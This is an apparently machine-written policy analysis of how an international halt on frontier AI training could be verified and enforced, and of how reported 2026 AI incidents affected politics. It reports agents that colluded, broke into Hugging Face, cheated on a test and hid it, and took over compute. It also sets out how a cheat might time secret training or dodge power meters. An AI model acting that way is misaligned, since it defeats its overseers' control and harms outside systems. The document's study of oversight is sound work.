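The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were close to the frontier in 2025, took only four or five times as much compute to train as this upper limit allows. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

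To enforce the limits, the United States, China and their partners would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what people did with them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners.

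The chip limit suits the training limits fairly well. If each H100 does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but take about five years to reach 10²⁴. With present methods, an unmonitored owner could therefore commit a small violation but not a large one.

Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), which would reduce the need for visits. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the monitoring.

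An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its members could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join, and could disrupt a dangerous project that went ahead anyway. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the two countries alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want the halt to cover the whole world.

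The halt could last for decades. One condition for ending it, quoted by Finke, is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The draft therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to resume. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and hurt financial markets. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse it, though less than if the race continued.

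### The hardwired pause

The draft depends on inspectors watching chips that can train new models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed phasing out those chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. Running a model means reading its billions of numbers, whereas training means changing them repeatedly, so a chip can be good at running models and nearly useless for training them. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds an approved model's numbers into the circuits, where nobody can change them. One such chip is the Taalas HC1, which *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) credits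 with ten times the performance of a general-purpose AI chip. Chips like this have been a poor investment because companies replace their models so often, but a pause would remove that problem.

As the new chips arrived, governments would retire the old ones. The public could keep using AI, and scientists might keep some training chips in internationally supervised "preserves" for declared research. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

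The plan makes several assumptions:

- The United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is pausing. The researchers don't assume that they trust each other.
- The supply chain for advanced chips stays concentrated. ASML's chip-printing machines, for example, depend on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss.
- Governments can find and register the vast majority of existing training chips.
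- A cheat needs an enormous number of chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of them for four to six months.

The main advantage of replacing the chips is a longer breakout time. A country that quit a treaty based only on inspections could start training the same day, whereas one that had retired its training chips would first have to make more. But this protection would take years to build up. Until then, the pause would depend on the same inspections as the draft treaty, and Fithian says the tools for checking that existing chips aren't training still need work.

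He also points out that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese training run on that scale would be very difficult.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday admit in Mint that leaders in both countries may lack the patience for a long pause, and that it may not last without a thorough count of existing chips. Inspectors would also have to watch chip factories closely. Unless regulators restrained them, companies that owned the approved models could become privileged monopolists, with no new competitors for a decade.

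### How secret training gets easier

The phrase about training efficiency is the most important qualification in the claim that a pause could last a decade. Suppose a frontier model takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a government secretly has 10,000 chips that each deliver 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. If it starts when the halt begins, the run will take

5×10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 4×10¹⁴) = 1.25×10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice. But if developers find ways to train equally good models with a third of the computing each year, the same result needs only a ninth of the computing two years later, and the run takes about 160 days. That rate is close to one that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, when they found that the computing needed for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months.

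| When the secret run starts | How long it takes | When it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the halt | 4 years | Year 4.0 |
| After 1 year | 16 months | Year 2.3 |
| After 2 years | 160 days | Year 2.4 |
| After 3 years | 54 days | Year 3.1 |

A cheat would do better to wait, because a run that begins after a year finishes well before one that begins immediately and gives inspectors less time to find it. If inspectors needed 90 days to detect a project and their governments needed another 60 to respond, they would barely be in time to stop a run that began in year two and would be too late to stop one that began in year three. At the same rate of improvement, after ten years the 16 chips that the draft treaty lets people keep unmonitored could complete the same training in about two weeks.

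These figures exaggerate the danger from a country that already has a frontier model, because it would gain little by secretly training another just as good. To gain a lead, it would have to train a better one. A run with ten times as much effective compute would take the same 10,000 chips more than four years if it began in year two, and about six months if it began in year four. A country that started behind would benefit just from catching up.

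The chips would be hard, but not impossible, to hide. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. According to *5G CATS* (2026), police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors accuse the owner of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Some of those servers held weaker chips, so the shipment was not equivalent to 10,000 H100s. Investigators in such cases have worked from shipping and payment records months or years after the event, which would be too slow to stop a 160-day training run.

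### Gan's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models another way a halt weakens over time. He starts from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Gan asks how long two rivals would find such a pause worth keeping.

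1. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81% of its progress.
2. If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it closes the gap. Catching up takes it 12 months instead of six.
3. Now both countries pause, but they keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. In the model, research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so two years into the pause the follower has 16 times as much computing and could do its own research four times as fast.
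4. If the follower then broke the pause in secret, it would reach the leader's frozen level sooner. At the start of the pause this would take 12 months. Two years later it would take 5.74 months. (The time doesn't fall to a quarter, partly because copying the leader's ideas doesn't depend on the follower's chips.)
5. With less time to respond, the leader must monitor more closely, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the cost reaches that limit when the follower would need only 6.89 months to catch up, which happens in month 18.9.

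After that month, a voluntary agreement is no longer worthwhile, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between their models is the same as on the first day.

The date is less certain than its decimal point makes it look. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's abilities. He assumes what each country gains from a pause, and he holds those gains and the cost of monitoring fixed. He also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond to an American-style breakout by the leader. If that window also shrank as computing grew, the agreement could fail sooner. The cost of monitoring includes money and effort but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Even while an agreement is worthwhile, both countries may end up racing, as in any assurance game.

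The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing. At the original cost, the agreement would hold until month 25.5 if both countries also made verified commitments to do more safety research. None of these dates is close to the 60 months that Plan A requires. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of chips therefore makes an agreement easier to police.

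Gan's general point is more certain than his date. If a halt stops training but lets both sides accumulate chips that can train, each side becomes able to cheat faster. The hardwired pause avoids much of this problem because the new chips couldn't train frontier models. A treaty could also cap the number of training chips. Neither measure would stop people from discovering better methods, which would also shorten the breakout time.

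### Checking research

For that reason, the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research restrictions, but does not settle exactly which research governments should forbid.

Small experiments are the main difficulty in checking a halt. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations only show their value at scale. Researchers would eventually need more chips to find out whether an idea improved a frontier model, and that would make them easier to catch.

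The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher estimates that the most important researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Many would stop simply because the work had become illegal and investors had left. He guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its present level, though he calls this speculative.

If he is right, a long halt becomes much more plausible. Suppose research effort fell to 10% of its current level and progress slowed in proportion. Ten years of halt would then improve efficiency only as much as one year does now, and the secret run on 10,000 chips would still take about 16 months in year ten, compared with less than an hour if research had not slowed.

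The best methods depend on whom the inspectors are trying to catch. A known company such as OpenAI could have inspectors working inside it full time, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. Software could screen its code for forbidden experiments and report only the violations, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. But someone would have to check that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the software.

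Other countries would rely on spies, interviews and whistleblowers to detect a secret government AI project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret AI project might need asylum for their whole family as well as money. Countries could also have the right to demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already do. No member has ever used that right, perhaps for fear of the embarrassment of a false accusation or the crisis that a true one would cause.

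Research by AI may be the hardest case. An AI system is easy to copy and much harder to notice than a team of people, especially if it can run on a home computer. Companies are already giving more of their research to AI systems, so the supply of researchers might not shrink even if every human complied. Governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people, but only the systems they knew about.

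### How an agreement ends

A government deciding whether to sign also wants to know how it can leave. Finke recommends a right to withdraw on four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data center to house those chips. The fastest large data center so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could be free to train again by the time the data center was finished.

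Four months' notice for withdrawal is fairly short. Of 86 international agreements that other researchers have studied, only about 28% had shorter notice periods. A short period would reassure a government that feared getting stuck in the agreement, but a government could also use the time to move its chips into place and begin training on the day it left, so other countries might want a longer one. A longer period would not help much against a country that ignored it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United Nations still doesn't accept the withdrawal as valid.

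A treaty without a withdrawal clause wouldn't necessarily bind its signatories forever. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. A single country can sometimes withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, but it would have to show that the old circumstances were essential to its consent. Governments would probably argue over whether a new AI model counted as such a change.

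If safety research succeeds, the halt could end gradually. Finke proposes that the signatories raise the limit on training in steps as they meet agreed conditions. They could limit a council of experts to narrow questions, such as whether anyone has found a way to prove mathematically that a model will obey certain rules. Such questions are easier to answer than whether training is safe, but they might not cover the real danger.

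A fixed expiry date is clearer, but it gives companies an incentive to prepare for the end of the halt. If they expected it to end on January 1, they would stockpile chips and plan huge training runs for January 2. Governments might then have to restrict the preparations too, which would be harder to check than training itself.

Good inspections can't keep a government in an agreement it wants to leave. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. An AI halt that spanned several American presidencies would face the same risk at every presidential election.

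### The skeptics' case

Some skeptics think a limit on training would miss too much of the progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a legal threshold can reach frontier-level performance if its owner gives it more computing power when it runs. Without a new training run, the model can then reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem, or work as one of several cooperating agents. Even the hardwired pause would permit this, because the approved models would have plenty of fast chips to run on.

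Supporters of a halt can answer that extra reasoning time is expensive and that the chips doing the reasoning are in data centers that inspectors could monitor. This limits the problem but doesn't solve it, so a halt to frontier training would probably greatly slow progress in capabilities, not stop it. Governments would have to judge whether the remaining progress was safe.

Existing chips are another weakness. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Governments that wait to start tracking will therefore have more chips to find. Untracked chips also make other kinds of evasion easier, including distributed training, in which a developer splits a run among many small sites.

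Fithian replies that businesses keep careful records of expensive equipment, partly to claim tax deductions. This is convincing for law-abiding companies, but smugglers falsify their paperwork, and a government building a secret data center would have no tax reason to keep records. A rough census might still be enough in the first years, when cheating would take many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. Governments could halt production if they had to, because few companies take part in it. A cheat would then be limited to the chips that already existed, some of which would wear out.

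Better training methods would weaken this protection over time. According to *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, one question behind the same paper was whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs become too small to police. The paper found that smuggling gets easier as a cheat needs fewer chips, but it found no number of chips at which the controls suddenly fail.

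One objection is that a long halt would require permanent surveillance. If 16 chips became enough to train a dangerous model, governments would have to lower the limit to eight, then two, and eventually monitor gaming computers. Scher's list already includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, sting operations and lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, advises governments not to create any regulatory body that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

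Supporters answer that most of the monitoring would fall on chips, factories and a few thousand specialists, not on the public. That is a good answer for a halt of a few years. Over decades, it holds only if research slows enough that small computers stay harmless, and slowing research requires watching researchers. A society might accept that for a few years if it expected safety research to succeed, but that success is not guaranteed.

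Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development. If so, the most beneficial halt would be a long one, which would also be the hardest to sustain.

### What governments could check now

Some methods are ready because they depend on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with access to buildings, work logs and internal messages. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points to a precedent in the 1987 missile treaty. For 13 years, American inspectors watched a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk from outside, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. Those inspectors checked what left a factory, whereas AI inspectors would read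 a company's private messages, and the companies have been reluctant to show everything even to friendly American evaluators. Inspectors also can't enter a laboratory they don't know about.

Other methods work in research but not yet in a treaty. When thousands of chips train one model, they repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that detects this rhythm even when the owner claims to be serving customers. It detected most disguised runs within a day. The method also limits false alarms, however often inspectors check the readings. That limit is needed because a daily test that wrongly flagged 1% of sites would produce ten false accusations a day across 1,000 sites. A cheat could make the method less effective by varying the amount of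 real work in each cycle, and every large site would still need a meter.

| Check | Readiness in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside known companies | Usable now | Exposes secrets |
| Tracking of newly made chips | Feasible, with few factories to watch | No agreement to do it |
| Count of existing chips | Possible but incomplete | Smuggled and secret stocks |
| Power meters that detect training | Works in research | Evasion, and unknown sites |
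| Tamper-resistant monitoring on chips | In development | Years of testing |
| Inference-only chips | A few products exist | Mass production |
| Checks on small experiments | No reliable method | Too little hardware to detect |

Governments could check a short halt on very large training runs with methods they already have, if they accepted intrusive inspections. A run on 100,000 chips is hard to disguise, and better training methods would take a year or two to shrink secret projects to a size that is easier to hide. Governments could not yet be confident of detecting violations of a ten-year halt. A government that wants a halt that long could sign for two years and make renewal depend on a better count of chips and better monitoring tools. It would then have to rely only on existing methods, though its rival would have to believe it was serious about renewing.

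Smaller steps would test the methods for checking a halt. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed that companies publish how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and capabilities research, and that independent auditors check the figures. Governments could then cap the share that goes to capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too little. But auditors who learned to measure that share would know much of what they need to check a halt.

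Better checks would matter most to governments that already want a halt but don't trust their rivals. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, and he expects that willingness to grow quickly if AI-enabled attacks cripple critical infrastructure.

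## How AI incidents change minds and policies

Most plans for a halt don't explain where the political will would come from, and their supporters often expect an AI disaster to supply it. In 1987, the American activist Bill Moyer used the term "trigger events" for well-publicized incidents that suddenly make people see a problem they had ignored. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the theory can now be compared with events.

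### Kingdon's three conditions

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why some ideas become law when they do. In a 1984 book, he concluded that a policy passes when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. He called these moments policy windows. They usually close quickly, because attention shifts to other issues or because officials have acted and consider the matter settled.

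A disaster can make people recognize a problem and may change the political mood, but someone must already have written a proposal. Kingdon also found that a disaster rarely achieves much by itself, and that it has more effect if it confirms an existing worry or if similar disasters follow. Advocates therefore spend years getting officials used to an idea, which Kingdon called "softening up".

### The incidents of 2026

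In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that the company launched about 10,000 agents, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Roughly 1,200 of them began messaging each other, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they spent days concealing it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

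OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and announced two days later that its models were responsible. It had missed several warning signs in the weeks before (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had got into outside systems three times during tests. On September 25, OpenAI said its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, though the information was public. The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data.

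None of the companies reported that anyone had been hurt, and such incidents were not new. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, only slightly more than the previous peak of 10.5 in March. People were alarmed that summer mainly by one severe and unusually well-documented case, rather than by the number of incidents.

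### What changed and what didn't

It is hard to tell whether the incidents changed researchers' minds, because nobody seems to have surveyed the same researchers before and after July. The incidents did change what some experts said in public. Amodei cited the breach when he called for pacing on September 12. In its first report, published that month, the UN's scientific panel on AI treated loss of control as a practical question of whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told senators on September 30, "These are our warning shots." He recommended independent evaluation, closer monitoring and keeping models' reasoning readable, all of which are compatible with continued training.

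OpenAI paused some of its training. It also introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehavior by its models, according to Siasat's *OpenAI says models engaged with US govt sites in 'unexpected ways'*. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules, but it had already proposed a federal system in June. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped releasing new models.

Legislators reacted fastest. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In early September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler followed with a bipartisan bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 9.

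Others used the breach to promote projects they already had. Jay Obernolte cited it as a reason to give the government's AI testing center more resources, and Lori Trahan urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act after Anthropic's disclosure (FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 testing bill. This fits Kingdon's finding that advocates often have a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

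By September 16, Congress's window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint call for control of frontier AI on September 21. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, but none from the United States or China. The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could convene governments when models cross set thresholds. The call is not binding, and its organizers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause,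 as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) points out.

The Trump administration's approach changed least. Its June executive order relied on voluntary commitments, and so did the White House Accord it negotiated after the breach.

| Change in 2026 | When | Role of the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | July | Prompted its introduction |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | August, September | Direct cause |
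| Leaders' call for control | September | One of the main reasons given |
| Push for the FRONTIER Act | From July | Added urgency to a draft from June |
| OpenAI's call for federal rules | September | Added urgency to a proposal from June |
| Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill | September | Smaller than that of Jacob Coxon's resignation |
| Push for chip restrictions | November | Small, since the Nvidia scandal drove it |

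The Senate talks involved Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the talks, Coxon's departure from Anthropic was the main reason for them. His resignation also seems to have done more for PauseAI, which gained volunteers much faster that week than after the breach. But the effects of the two events are hard to separate. A warning that AI companies could lose control was probably more believable in September because one of them had just done so.

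By Kingdon's standards, then, only part of what a halt needed was in place. Officials recognized a problem, but many thought it was poor containment, not frontier training itself. Sanders and Casar had proposed a halt, but they published their summary six weeks after OpenAI's announcement and didn't introduce the bills until late September. Political will was the largest gap. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast barely changed between February and late September.

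### Chernobyl, Fukushima and Germany

Nuclear power shows how much the effect of an accident depends on what came before it. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and fallout reached West Germany. Parents kept their children out of sandpits, and the Social Democrats, then in opposition, called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. But Helmut Kohl's government kept the reactors running and won the next election. A new reactor opened at Brokdorf in October 1986, and others followed.

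In March 2011, a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan, about 9,000 kilometers from Germany. The accident released less radiation than Chernobyl and harmed nobody in Germany. Within days, Angela Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest German reactors to shut down. That June, parliament voted by a large majority to close all the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short delay during an energy crisis.

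The main difference was that Germany already had a plan to close its reactors by 2011. A movement against nuclear power had been growing since the 1970s and had helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998. In 2002, that government passed a law that would have closed the last reactors in about 2022. Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, months before Fukushima, and the extension was unpopular. So the accident mostly returned Germany to its earlier timetable.

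Merkel also had an urgent political reason to act. Baden-Württemberg was due to vote two weeks after the tsunami, and her party lost the state anyway, after governing it for 58 years. The accident was also harder to blame on incompetence than Chernobyl, which supporters of nuclear power could attribute to a badly designed Soviet reactor. Merkel, a trained physicist, said she had changed her mind because the disaster had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan.

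After the Fukushima accident, Britain, France and the United States reviewed the safety of their reactors and kept them. China stopped approving new reactors, then resumed in 2012. Whether a country abandoned nuclear power, reviewed its reactors or paused approvals depended on what it had wanted before the accident.

On AI policy, the United States in 2026 looks more like West Germany in 1986. It has a worried public and an opposition politician with a plan, but no earlier law to return to. A halt to AI training is also harder than Germany's nuclear phase-out, because Germany could close its reactors whether or not France did the same, without falling behind in a race that its leaders thought would decide the future.

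### How a trigger can fail

People can get used to incidents. NASA engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's rocket seals on several flights before the seals failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986. Each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Something similar could happen with AI. Altman said in September that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event OpenAI had found. If later incidents are milder, people may find them reassuring. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs for secretly copying outgoing email but had never run them, which might have been a major story a year earlier.

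People may also blame a single company. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless", and a nonprofit group sued the company on September 29 to keep its agents out of other people's computers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) attributes the breach to OpenAI's own choices about what to test and which safeguards to leave off. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argues more broadly that politicians have lost control of the companies, not the technology, and that the threat of prison or huge fines would soon stop the recklessness (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

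If the incidents came from ordinary negligence rather than uncontrollable technology, the remedy is liability and better containment. A halt is unnecessary, because a careful company can fix negligence and keep training. Alberto considers the distinction irrelevant to Amodei's case, but it matters a great deal to the case for a halt. Agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also misbehaved, which is the best evidence against blaming OpenAI alone, but it doesn't rule out negligence across the industry.

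AI companies could also respond to incidents with more secrecy. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Senator Andy Kim worries that many incidents never become public. OpenAI's partial disclosure about the Hugging Face incident led to an investigation and a lawsuit, so a rival might conclude that keeping quiet is safer. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots who promptly report their unintentional mistakes to a confidential system have usually escaped penalties.

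Fear can also speed up a race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and within a year the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. A cyberattack by a Chinese AI system might have a similar effect, since Bessent already argues that better American models are the best defense against Chinese ones. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned part of this reasoning at the September hearing, doubting that China's government, which controls its internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. That is a good reason to expect China to regulate AI agents, but it could do so and still train more capable ones.

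Finally, legislators may act quickly and badly. The Kill Switch Act exempts tests, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Germany also made expensive mistakes when it closed nuclear plants. Courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully by closing the Biblis plant in March 2011 without giving its owner a proper hearing. Economists estimated in 2022 that the wider shutdown had cost Germany €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal replaced much of the lost power.

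### Is it reckless to wait for harm?

Anyone who believes that frontier training endangers everyone has a strong reason not to wait for a disaster to prove it. Waiting leaves supporters of a halt with the burden of proof, and the proof they need is the damage they want to prevent. Waiting isn't always necessary, since biologists called for restraint over recombinant DNA and mirror life before either had hurt anybody. Most people who talk about trigger events would reply that they are predicting how politics works, not hoping for harm. That reply is fair if they also keep trying to persuade people in the meantime.

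More worryingly, an event large enough to persuade governments might be too large to recover from. Suppose the Hugging Face incident scores 1 for severity, an incident that would bring about a halt scores 10, and one beyond recovery scores 100. If each new record were no more than ten times as severe as the last, at least one incident would score between 10 and 100 before any reached 100, and governments would be warned in time. With larger jumps, the first incident severe enough to persuade them might already be beyond recovery.

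There is some reason to fear a large jump in severity, because a sufficiently capable system trying to escape control might avoid small failures that people would notice. The agents in July had already tried to hide their cheating. But the severity needed to persuade people isn't fixed. Fukushima changed German policy without hurting any Germans, because the country was prepared for the decision. If similar preparation lowered the score needed for a halt from 10 to 5, incidents could become up to twenty times as severe at each step and still give a warning in time.

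### What would have to be ready

The most useful preparation would be to give an agency the legal power to stop training immediately. Aviation regulators already had this kind of power when a second Boeing 737 Max crashed on March 10, 2019. China grounded the plane the next day and the United States did so on March 13, without any new law. American airlines couldn't fly it again until regulators approved changes 20 months later. No American agency has a comparable power over AI training. Congress could create one and specify what would trigger it. For example, if a company's AI agents broke into outside systems without instructions, the company might have to stop frontier training for 90 days while investigators worked, and show that it had fixed the cause before resuming.

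Those investigators would need a right of entry. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the July breach because OpenAI agreed to work with them. The new House caucus on AI safety plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues, but it would rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. A permanent board with access to companies' records could find out sooner whether the model or its handling was at fault, which would help Congress decide whether better containment was enough.

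A joint halt with China would also require preparation before an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents before the two could use their planned incident channel. To agree on a halt after a report, they would also need a draft agreement that both had already studied and a count of the chips it would cover. Negotiators would struggle to produce either in the few weeks before attention moved on.

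Supporters also need politicians who are willing to push for a halt after an incident. The midterms brought in at least one more, William Lawrence of Michigan, who called for a pause on AI development during his campaign (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Supporters would need Republicans as well, because Trump could veto a bill. Sanders and Casar's bill, the only one for a halt now before Congress, lapses on January 3, so if another breach happened later that month, they would first have to reintroduce it.
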